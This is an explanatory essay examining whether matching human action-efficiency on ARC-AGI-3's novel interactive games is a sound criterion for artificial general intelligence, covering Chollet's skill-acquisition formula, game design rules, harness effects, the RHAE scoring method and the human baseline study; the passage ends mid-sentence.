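# Is matching human efficiency on novel interactive tasks a sound milestone for artificial general intelligence?

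## What is the proposed milestone, and what kind of test does it refer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the general ability that people have. A chess program can only play chess, but an AGI could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then Portuguese, as a person can. Researchers disagree about what exactly such a system would have to do, so they have no shared way to tell when someone has built one. Some would say AGI has arrived when machines can do most economically valuable work. Others propose that it will have arrived when a machine can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as a person can.

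The learning proposal goes back to François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests based on this idea and runs competitions around them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reserves the name AGI for a system that can learn any skill a person can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can". On its *ARC-AGI-3* web page, written while this newest test was still in development, the foundation concluded that we can declare that AGI has arrived once an artificial system matches human learning efficiency.

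Under that definition, a system must be able to learn anything a person can, and it must learn at least as efficiently. A program that beats every human at Go after millions of practice games fails the second condition. The first rules out a program that learns one kind of puzzle as fast as a person but can learn nothing else. Skill alone counts for little here because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues, a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" it.

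To make the definition measurable, ARC Prize uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another and, where humans have taken the same test, with humans. Its ARC-AGI series has had three generations. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of small coloured "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require more steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, treats this as a much bigger change than the one from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, because the player now has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting.

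### Two games as a first-time player meets them

The screen shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A short prompt accompanies it, beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt concerns the format of the reply and gives no rules or hint of what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human test-takers received the same prompt as the AI systems, along with the list of actions available in the game.

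ARC Prize's documentation lists seven actions and a reset. Four of the actions roughly correspond to up, down, left and right. The effect of a fifth differs from game to game (it might rotate something, attach it, or fire). The other two are a click on any cell of the grid and an undo. Each game uses a subset of these. Where a game allows clicking, the player learns only that clicking is possible and has to find out which of the 4,096 cells respond. Apart from brief animations after a move, nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

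In the game code-named ls20, the player presses an arrow key and sees what moves. A bar on the screen gets shorter with every step, and when it runs out the level starts again. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe the preview version of the game level by level. In the first level, an object changes the shape of a "key", and the exit opens once the key has the right shape. (The words "key" and "exit" are the researchers' own. The screen shows only coloured shapes.) The second level adds pellets that refill the bar. In the third, the key has a colour as well as a shape, and by the eighth and last, the player can see only part of the map. The only feedback is that the next level appears when the player finishes the current one.

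The version of ls20 that ARC Prize later tried out on people has seven levels, and six of 13 players finished it.

A second game, r11l, uses only clicks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) includes a briefing on the game's opening frame that separates what can be measured from what must be guessed. In the frame, two diamonds and a disc lie in an open black area. Grey lines join the disc to each diamond, and the disc sits at the midpoint between them. Elsewhere, a dotted ring encloses an empty space of five cells by five, the same size as the disc and each diamond. The guesses are that the ring is the goal, that the diamonds are handles that jump to wherever the player clicks, and that a white bar counts the moves left. Clicking once on an empty spot tests the guess about the diamonds. If it is right, and if the disc belongs in the ring, the player has to place the diamonds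 on opposite sides of the ring so that their midpoint falls inside it. All ten people who tried r11l finished it.

Most people would do this sort of reasoning without noticing. ARC Prize divides it into four abilities, which together make up what it calls agentic intelligence:

- Exploration is getting information by acting. The trial click in r11l is an example.
- Modelling is turning what one has seen into a general account that predicts what will happen next, such as "the disc stays halfway between the diamonds".
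- Goal-setting means picking out a state worth reaching when nobody has named one. The player has to decide that the ring matters.
- Planning and execution covers finding a sequence of moves to that state and changing course when something unexpected happens.

The two earlier generations tested only the modelling part, since they gave the examples and the task was always the same. The new benchmark is intended to test all four abilities, but it doesn't score them separately. A player who stalls on the third level of ls20 may have failed to explore, or may have explored well and planned badly, and the result looks the same in either case.

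### The rules for making a game

ARC Prize set up a small in-house studio to make the games by hand, under constraints that follow from the definition. Because the games are meant to compare how efficiently a person and a machine learn, neither should start with knowledge that the other lacks. The games may therefore draw only on core knowledge priors, the basic notions that people have from birth or soon after. These include the idea that objects persist and can collide, simple geometry such as inside and outside, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The designers may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions like green for "go". Each game has a longer informal name, but ARC Prize publishes only its four-character code, because the name could give away what the player is supposed to do.

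Each game must also be new compared with both existing video games and the other games in the set. ARC Prize has a practical check for the second requirement. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined, the games probably share too much to count as distinct.

Each game is meant to be difficult because of how its mechanics combine. Every game has several mechanics and at least six levels, and the designers consider it a mistake to simply scale up a single mechanic from level to level. The first level serves as a tutorial and is easy enough that players can sometimes win it by luck. ARC Prize calculated that a player pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of the game ls20. It wanted luck to be useless on later levels, and ran a million random steps to check that random play won none of them. The games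 are also deterministic. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a format in which every attempt starts from the same state and the same sequence of actions always produces the same result.

In the final stage of selection, about ten members of the public tried each candidate game, with one attempt each and no practice. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them independently completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments (its word for the games) means that each game met this standard, not that an ordinary person can solve all of them. People tried 414 candidates, and the finished benchmark has 135.

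### Public and hidden games

The 135 environments fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" environments for testing commercial models. It has to run these tests through the model makers' online interfaces, which creates a small risk that the games will leak. The other 55 are "fully private", used for the prize competition and shared with very few partners. It is unusual for so few of the environments to be public; ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one.

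Only results on the hidden sets count, because the definition concerns tasks the learner has not met before, and nobody can guarantee that about a game that has been on the internet for months. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves, without learning anything. The public games are also meant as a demonstration and are easier by design, while the hidden ones use a wider range of mechanics with little overlap. For both reasons, ARC Prize says it will never put a public-set score on its official leaderboard. When a news report gives a company's ARC-AGI-3 score without further comment, the number should come from the 55 semi-private games, but this is worth checking.

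### The software between the model and the game

A person can see the game, make moves and remember what happened, but a language model needs other software, called a harness, to play. The harness puts each frame in the model's prompt, passes the move in the model's reply to the game and controls how much of the game's history the model sees. It may also supply tools, such as a place to write and run code.

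The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. Before launch, ARC Prize tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a variant of the game tr87. The model scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% either way. The Duke team had developed its harness with a few of the public games in mind, and ARC Prize concluded that a score obtained this way partly reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

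ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions, set out in its testing policy. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's model. Under it, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and summarizing long histories. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and is incomplete unless the harness is named.

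### Human parity, and no declaration of AGI

In March 2026, every leading AI system that ARC Prize tested scored below 1% on the foundation's new test. According to Semafor, the foundation said the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrived. The following month, ARC Prize published its data on human players, opening with the sentence "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." It presented the dataset as proof that AGI did not yet exist.

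The gap on these games closed within half a year. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model had needed fewer actions than the human baseline (the median among people who completed the level) on 96% of levels. The model achieved this with the Provider Adapter harness, where its best score was 99.9%, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness. ARC Prize described the result as matching and surpassing human parity. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the same day that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said.

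ARC Prize disagreed. "We are not claiming that it is AGI," it wrote, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation pointed out that it had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. The foundation also argued that the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals.

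Strictly speaking, this is consistent. If a system falls far short of people on easy games, then it cannot learn everything that people can, so the low scores in March were good evidence that AGI had not arrived. A high score is weaker evidence that it has arrived, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the benchmark samples one family of small games. But ARC Prize had also proposed learning efficiency as the basis for declaring AGI, and ARC-AGI-3 was its test of that efficiency. If matching humans on the test is not enough, then either the games capture too little of human learning, counting actions captures too little of efficiency, or the milestone needs an additional requirement.

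## Why should learning as efficiently as a person count as general intelligence?

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing why anyone would define general intelligence by how a system learns rather than, more simply, by what it can do. The argument begins with chess, which many researchers in the 1970s thought took the full range of human thought. The psychologist Allen Newell listed search, planning, memory and several kinds of learning among the abilities that human players use, and researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), researchers found that they had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought. Neither the program nor the know-how was of any use outside similar board games.

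### How a developer can buy skill

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. We can't assume the same of a machine that plays well, because it may have acquired the skill in some other way. Chollet describes two such ways.

One is built-in knowledge, as when an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying a reply to every question in advance. The chatbot may answer perfectly, but the engineer did all the thinking. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

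The other is data. A program could store a huge number of video game situations, each with a good move, and play by finding the stored situation closest to the current one and copying its move. With enough entries, it could play any game for which a developer can generate unlimited examples, but it could handle almost nothing unlike those examples. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were closer to this program than their results suggested. OpenAI had trained a system called Five on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2. Five could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, but it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

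Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself the task of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to build such a task. The milestone's soundness depends on whether the benchmark's 135 small games amount to a broad range.

### The formula

Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency accounts for a learner's prior knowledge and experience, and also for how far the tasks push it beyond that experience. To make this exact, he separates the learner from what it produces. During training on a task, the learner responds to situations, gets feedback and updates itself. At the end it produces a "skill program", a frozen procedure for that one task, which then has to respond to new situations without the learner. Chollet attributes skill to this program and intelligence to the learner that produced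 it.

He measures knowledge in units of program length. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description that produces it. If a learner already holds something useful, the description of what is still missing gets shorter, and the saving shows how much the learner knew. With the subscripts trimmed, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \,\in\, \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

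where the terms have these meanings:

- The **scope** is the set of tasks *T* over which one takes the average. Each task has a weight ω, which stands for how much we care about it, and a threshold θ, the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- A **curriculum** *C* is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the learner goes through, and *p* is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that end in sufficient skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses credit for the other half.
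- **Priors** *P* are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the learner has before training begins. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- **Experience** *E* is the relevant information that the learner receives during training and that is still new to it, again as a share of the solution's length. If a learner fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again.
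- **Generalisation difficulty** *GD* is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the learner's initial knowledge and the simplest program that would have handled the training perfectly. (Chollet's prose calls this the share that those two things "explain", but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. It is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples is a poor guide to new ones. In a small example from Chollet, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. The training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if greater than zero", but this fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

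### Equal skill, different intelligence

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long, and three systems all end up playing it equally well. The figures are invented, and weight, threshold and probability are all 1.

The first system starts with 100 bits of relevant knowledge and absorbs another 300 from its training levels in one pass. It has to supply the remaining 600 by generalising. The second system starts with the same knowledge and sees the same levels, but it needs several passes, and the same clues repeatedly count as new information, for a total of 1,400 bits. A developer has built 900 of the 1,000 bits into the third system beforehand. It picks up 50 from the levels and has to supply only 50 itself.

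| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 |
| Pre-loaded program | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |

A test of skill would give all three the same score. The formula scores the quick learner nearly four times as high as the slow one and about thirty times as high as the pre-loaded program. Built-in knowledge lowers the score by both increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator. A system that knows the whole solution in advance scores zero, however well it plays.

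Nobody can run this calculation on a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet speaks instead of optimising for "a computable approximation". He also says that the weights are subjective, and that efficiency could be measured in computation, time, energy or risk. He chose information because he thought it most useful for research at the time. The ARC-AGI-3 score is much simpler still, since it counts only actions. The formula does, however, make clear what a fair test would have to hold constant.

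### Why the test should be interactive

The original ARC puzzles held experience constant by giving every test-taker the same few examples, 3.3 per task on average. This is fair, but the results show only whether each test-taker succeeded, not how many of the examples each one needed.

Chollet listed this among the weaknesses of his own benchmark in 2019. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for new inputs, propose answers and get feedback until it was reliably right. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed, which he considered a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it. He also proposed turning existing games into tests of learning. A developer might train a system on Dota 2, and an examiner would measure how quickly it learned similar games that the developer had not known would be in the test. He pointed out that a strong human player can play a brand-new Dota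 2 character well at the first attempt.

In a game without instructions, the player's own moves determine what the player sees. In r11l, someone who clicks to test a guess about the diamonds gets more information per click than someone who clicks at random. So the number of moves reflects how well the player chose its experiments as well as how well it learned from them. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, argues more broadly that static benchmarks cannot capture intelligence properly because "reality is interactive". He adds that games can also test long-term planning and how players update their beliefs as they go.

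The formula doesn't imply that a test should hide the goal. The 2019 theory can describe tasks with little or no feedback, but it assumes that the learner is trying to become skilled and doesn't address why. *ARC-AGI-3* argues for hidden goals on the grounds that the ability to pick out a worthwhile goal without instructions is a cornerstone of autonomy. That is plausible, but hiding the goal means that the benchmark tests somewhat more than skill-acquisition efficiency as Chollet first defined it, and a system could fail because it can't pick out the goal.

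### Why people are the yardstick

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to look for an absolute scale of efficiency that covers people, animals and machines. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do well on some problems only because it makes assumptions that suit them.

Human intelligence is also general only within limits. People can find close to the shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. They handle puzzles in two dimensions very well, three dimensions less well and four hardly at all. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. A fit person can do things human bodies did not evolve for, such as swimming, climbing and playing basketball, but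 would die at once on Venus.

On this view, intelligence is general only over some scope, and the range of things people can learn is the only scope researchers can currently assess. ARC Prize adds that the human mind is "our only existence proof of general intelligence". Chollet sets conditions for comparing a machine with a person: both must be able to learn the same tasks, the comparison must use a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and they should start with similar knowledge. Under these conditions, whichever needs less experience is more intelligent.

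This is a good argument for using human tasks, but it gives much less support to using human efficiency as the threshold for general intelligence. Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" and describes a spectrum, on which he sees no reason to think that people are at the top. The human level is a reference point on that spectrum, and nothing in the theory predicts a sudden change there.

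### A similar case from cognitive science

Research on human learning also leads to nearly the same test. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of how people learn from so little. Chollet is one of its 14 authors, so the paper is not an outside endorsement. But most of them, including the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, work at universities, and the argument rests on psychology and does not use Chollet's formula.

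Their answer is that people build world models. A world model is an internal picture of an environment, with its objects, rules and causes, that lets its owner work out what would happen if they did something. Some world models are specific, like a mental map of New York City. Others are abstract, like a general sense of how objects move, which is just as useful in the next city. When something new happens, the learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

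$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega)\, P(\Omega)$$

Here Ω is a possible model of the environment and *e* is what the learner has observed. A model is more credible if it makes the observation likely and was plausible to begin with. Abstract models supply that initial plausibility. For example, a person who has played one platform game starts the next with a short list of rules worth considering, and so needs few observations to pick the right one. People also learn faster by looking for observations that distinguish between rival models, and developmental psychologists see the beginnings of this in infants.

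This account explains how efficient learning might work, which the formula leaves open. It also shows why comparisons with people are difficult. Much of an adult's abstract knowledge comes from years of earlier experience, and in Chollet's terms all of that counts as priors. ARC-AGI-3 restricts its games to core knowledge, which is meant to avoid this problem.

Ying and colleagues propose testing this ability in machines with "novel games", in which the rules, the objects or the aim are hidden or change during play. Each game should require a new world model and be intuitive to average people, and the collection should be varied. An early version of ARC-AGI-3 is one of their four examples. Another, AutumnBench, lets the player explore a small grid world without a goal. It then tests the player's understanding by asking it to fill in a missing part of a scene, find where the rules have stopped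 holding, or make a plan. This separates understanding how the world works from playing well, which ARC-AGI-3's single score cannot do.

They want more varied games than ARC-AGI-3 has. Some would require the player to work out what other players believe and intend. Others would come with spoken or written instructions, or a demonstration, because people learn from one another as well as by trial and error.

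They cite 2021 experiments by Tsividis and colleagues as evidence that efficiency reveals something about how a player learns. People generally learned unfamiliar video games within minutes, and they explored by heading for the places that would show how the game worked. A program designed to build explicit models of each game also explored in a structured way, but sometimes less efficiently than people. A standard deep-learning system often wandered all over the screen. These results fit the theory, although the experiments compared only two kinds of program with people.

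Ying and colleagues concede that a very large system without any structured world model might still adapt quickly, and they call this an open empirical question. If it can, a low action count would not show that a system had learned in anything like the human way. They also describe rapid adaptation as "a critical component of artificial general intelligence", which is a weaker claim than ARC Prize's definition. If adaptation is only one of several necessary components, a machine that adapts quickly may still lack another and so not be an AGI.

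### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for the milestone looks like this:

1. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task through built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at known tasks therefore doesn't show intelligence.
2. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.
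3. Intelligence is general if it covers the tasks that people can learn, and human efficiency is the standard to meet.
4. So a system that can learn any skill a person can, at least as efficiently, is an AGI.
5. The number of actions a player needs in unfamiliar games without instructions measures how efficiently it learns.
6. A system that learns these games as efficiently as people do can learn the other things that people learn as efficiently too.
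7. So a system that matches people on these games is an AGI.

People who discuss the milestone often run together three claims that need different amounts of this.

**A remaining gap between AI and human learning shows that AGI has not been reached.** ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* web page, which dates from the preview, states, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This treats human-level learning as a necessary condition for AGI, so one clear failure to match it is enough to rule a system out, without any assumption about skills outside the games.

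A low score counts against general intelligence only if it reflects a failure to learn. It may partly reflect the harness, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 played tr87. The gap between the system and people should also appear across many games. Seven of the 13 people who tried ls20 never finished it, and nobody would say that they lack general intelligence. Scores below 1% across 55 games, however, are strong evidence that a system lacks it.

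**A system that learns every human skill as efficiently as people do is AGI.** This follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", together with the requirement that the system can learn *any* human skill. Because the claim is true by definition, no experiment could refute it, and one can only ask whether the definition is a good one. The definition is stricter than Chollet's formula, which averages over tasks. A system that learned half of all human skills at several times human speed and the other half not at all could have an excellent average and still not meet the definition.

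No one can test every skill, so Kamradt has offered a more practical criterion. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, he says that AGI will have arrived once nobody can find a problem that people can solve and AI can't. By this criterion, researchers look for another gap each time AI masters a benchmark, and the case for AGI grows as they keep failing to find one. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly calls the gap "definitionally a moving target".

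Matching human efficiency on one benchmark's games would not by itself show AGI. That conclusion also needs step 6, the assumption that efficient learning in these games carries over to everything else, and neither Chollet's formula nor his definition provides that assumption.

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a program with human-level ability on his puzzles could probably be applied to about the same range of tasks as human thought. His evidence was that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But he called the idea "highly speculative", compared it to Newell's hopes for chess, and listed the lack of evidence about what the puzzles predict as a weakness of the benchmark.

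I find the comparison with chess hard to get around.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and chess skill tends to go with general ability. Chollet himself argued, about Deep Blue, that such a pattern need not hold for a machine. The games are a better test than chess because each one is new and winning requires some learning on the spot, so it is reasonable to expect a system that learns 55 unfamiliar games to learn a 56th. Expecting it to learn languages, surgery or how to run a business requires evidence about those skills, or at least about skills more like them than the games are.

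### Objections

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, one speaker doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet largely agrees. He writes that he meant his definition as a guide for research, and that it is not the "one true" definition and doesn't capture every facet of intelligence. This defence of the definition is sensible, but it weakens the case for the milestone. If step 2 is a useful choice and not a discovery, people who choose a different definition don't have to accept that AGI has arrived when a system meets the standard.

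Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence by achievement instead of learning efficiency. Chollet reports that in 2007 they condensed some 70 definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition leaves out how much practice the agent needed. If both have finished practising when the test begins, a system that mastered a thousand environments through centuries of simulated play achieves more than one that picked up fifty in an afternoon, and so counts as more intelligent.

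Chollet replies that a wide range of environments has to include some that nobody prepared the agent for, where it can achieve its goals only by learning. Slow learning then makes the agent less intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition too. The two sides disagree about environments that developers *can* prepare for. If most of what we want machines to do happens in such environments, learning efficiency matters less than Chollet thinks. Either way, Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't support the claim that one benchmark is enough, since a few dozen grid games are a small part of a wide range of environments.

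José Hernández-Orallo, who has written extensively on evaluating AI, accepts much of the case against measuring intelligence by skill. Chollet cites his observation that AI has been very successful at building systems that perform tasks without being intelligent. But Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have also proposed a "universal psychometrics" that would extend mental testing to any system, including animals and machines. From this point of view, step 3 looks too centered on humans. A machine might learn efficiently over a vast range of problems that people can't handle and still miss the milestone because it was slow at a few things people find easy.

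Chollet disagrees with both this programme and Legg and Hutter's because they aim for a single absolute scale. He argues that anyone measuring intelligence has to specify which tasks the measure covers, and that we would hardly recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities had no overlap with ours. An earlier test of Hernández-Orallo's, the C-Test, used a program to generate its problems, and Chollet also worried that a developer could reverse-engineer the program and so solve every problem at once.

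The reply works as a defence of *human-like* general intelligence, which is what Chollet says he wants to measure, though it doesn't rule out other kinds. A machine that falls short of people on ARC-AGI-3 therefore lacks the generality that people have, but it might still be more capable than any person over some other range of tasks.

An employer who needs someone to process invoices doesn't care how they learned to do it. Similarly, a machine that could do every human job would transform the world even if its makers had trained it for each job separately at enormous expense. Chollet's formula could give such a machine a score close to zero, which seems odd for a system that can do everything we can.

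ARC Prize replies that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Chollet had already accepted that skill is the right thing to measure if one wants only the task as specified, but he worries about situations nobody foresaw. When the work changes, a system that learns slowly needs its developers again, and they have to pay for the new skill as they paid for the old one. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the same point about current reasoning models, which can automate a field once developers have assembled the necessary knowledge and an exact way to check answers, both expensive.

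How much this matters depends on how often work changes and how cheap retraining becomes. The same paper predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, but says the models behind them still fall short of AGI. It therefore predicts enormous economic effects from systems that don't meet its own milestone, so anyone mainly concerned with those effects should track something else.

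## How is human efficiency measured, and what does a score of 100% mean?

Judging whether a machine learns a game as efficiently as a person requires counting how many moves people need, and people differ a great deal. ARC Prize had members of the public play its games and took a middling result on each level as the human baseline. It now compares machines with that baseline to produce a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). The average person who took part in the study would not have scored 100%, although that score sounds as though it means "as good as a person".

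### From moves to a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts every command that reaches the game as an action. Whatever the model does between moves, such as reasoning or using a tool, is free. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. For each level that the machine completes, divide the human baseline by the number of actions the machine took, and square the result. A machine that matches the baseline gets 1, and one that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter. A level that it doesn't complete counts as 0.
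2. If the result is above 1.15, reduce it to 1.15.
3. Average the level scores within each game, giving each level a weight equal to its number, so that the fourth level counts four times as much as the first. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the machine completed.
4. Average the game scores, with every game counting equally.

In symbols, take a game with *n* levels, of which the machine completes the first *k*. If *h* is the human baseline on a level and *a* is the machine's action count, the level score *S* and the game score *E* are

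$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right), \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and the total score is the mean of *E* over all the games.

Later levels carry more weight because they require most of what the player has learned so far, while a player may win the first level by luck. ARC Prize compares players level by level because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, a little waste on the sixth level would affect the score more than everything that happened on the first.

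Suppose a game has five levels, with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. (The numbers are invented, and real games have at least six levels.) A machine completes the first four levels in 10, 25, 30 and 80 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Machine | Ratio | Squared | Weight × squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
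| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.28 out of a possible 15, so the machine scores 41.9%. It would score 50.7% without squaring, and 66.7% if only completion counted. It loses 33 percentage points by failing the last level and another 20 by taking 80 moves instead of 40 on the fourth.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a machine on any level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so this one would have had 250 actions to complete the fifth level. The cutoff hardly affects scores, because a machine that takes that many actions scores only 4% for the level.

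### The cap on a level

ARC Prize describes the 1.15 cap inconsistently. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the text next to the equation gives a range of 0% to 115%. The scoring documentation also limits a machine's score on a level to 1.15, and ARC Prize announced the cap in April 2026 as an increase from 100% to 115%. The formula above therefore squares the ratio before applying the cap.

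The maximum score for a level matters because a machine can use a score above 100% on one level to make up for a score below 100% on another. Suppose the machine in the example had earned the maximum on each of the first four levels. If the maximum is 1.15, it could take up to 59 actions on the fifth level, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100% for the game. If the maximum were 1.32, it could take up to 83.

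A machine can score 100% while falling somewhat behind the human baseline on a few levels, as long as it completes them and makes up the difference by beating the baseline elsewhere in the same game. ARC Prize's statement that a machine scoring 100% has equalled or beaten the baseline on every level is therefore not quite right. A surplus can't make up for an unfinished level or carry over to another game, so a total score of 100% still requires finishing every level of every game.

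### How ARC Prize tested people

During the 2025 preview, more than 1,200 people played the first few games online. ARC Prize decided not to base its scores on these players because some might have practised anonymously before logging in (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025).

For the full benchmark, it recruited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received between $115 and $140 for completing a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to them. They got a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and had to stop after 30. Each person had one attempt at a game, and a candidate game qualified only if at least two of about ten players finished it.

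Players could restart their current level at any time. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, some did so after finding the solution, to complete the level more efficiently. Unless their moves before the restart also count, their results come from a second try, which would make the human baseline slightly harder to match than one based only on first attempts.

ARC Prize reported 458 participants in a post on 14 April 2026, 486 in the version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated six days later, and approximately 500 in September, which is presumably 486 rounded up. It doesn't appear to have explained the difference between 458 and 486. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games without really trying, and the lower figure may leave those people out. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have published a separate paper on the human study, so the main accounts are the April post and *ARC-AGI-3*.

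The 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, or about six attempts per person and seven per game. The same paper, however, gives averages of nine games per session and ten players per game. The difference may be partly because ARC Prize counted an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves. These discrepancies don't change the scoring rule, but they make it harder to tell whose results went into the baselines.

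The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, with medians of 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones. Most people who failed a game therefore stopped long before the time limit. Because participants earned $5 for each game they finished, it made sense to leave a hard one and try another, so the completion rates partly reflect how long people were willing to persist. The payment also gave them no reason to use fewer moves, since finishing a level in 60 actions earned as much as finishing it in 20.

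### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize has published move-by-move records of 342 human attempts at the 25 public games. In 145 of them, or 42%, the player finished every level. Excluding the game lp85, which accounts for 54 of the attempts, raises the figure only to 45%. Completion rates varied widely between games. Only two of 14 players finished bp35, and in 15 of the 25 games, more than half the players failed to finish.

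This is consistent with ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means only that at least two people, not necessarily the same two each time, finished each game. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the 100% human score listed for the previous benchmark rested on a similar standard.

Two finishers out of ten is also a fairly low bar. Imagine a game that only one person in ten is able to finish. The chance that ten random players include at least two who can is

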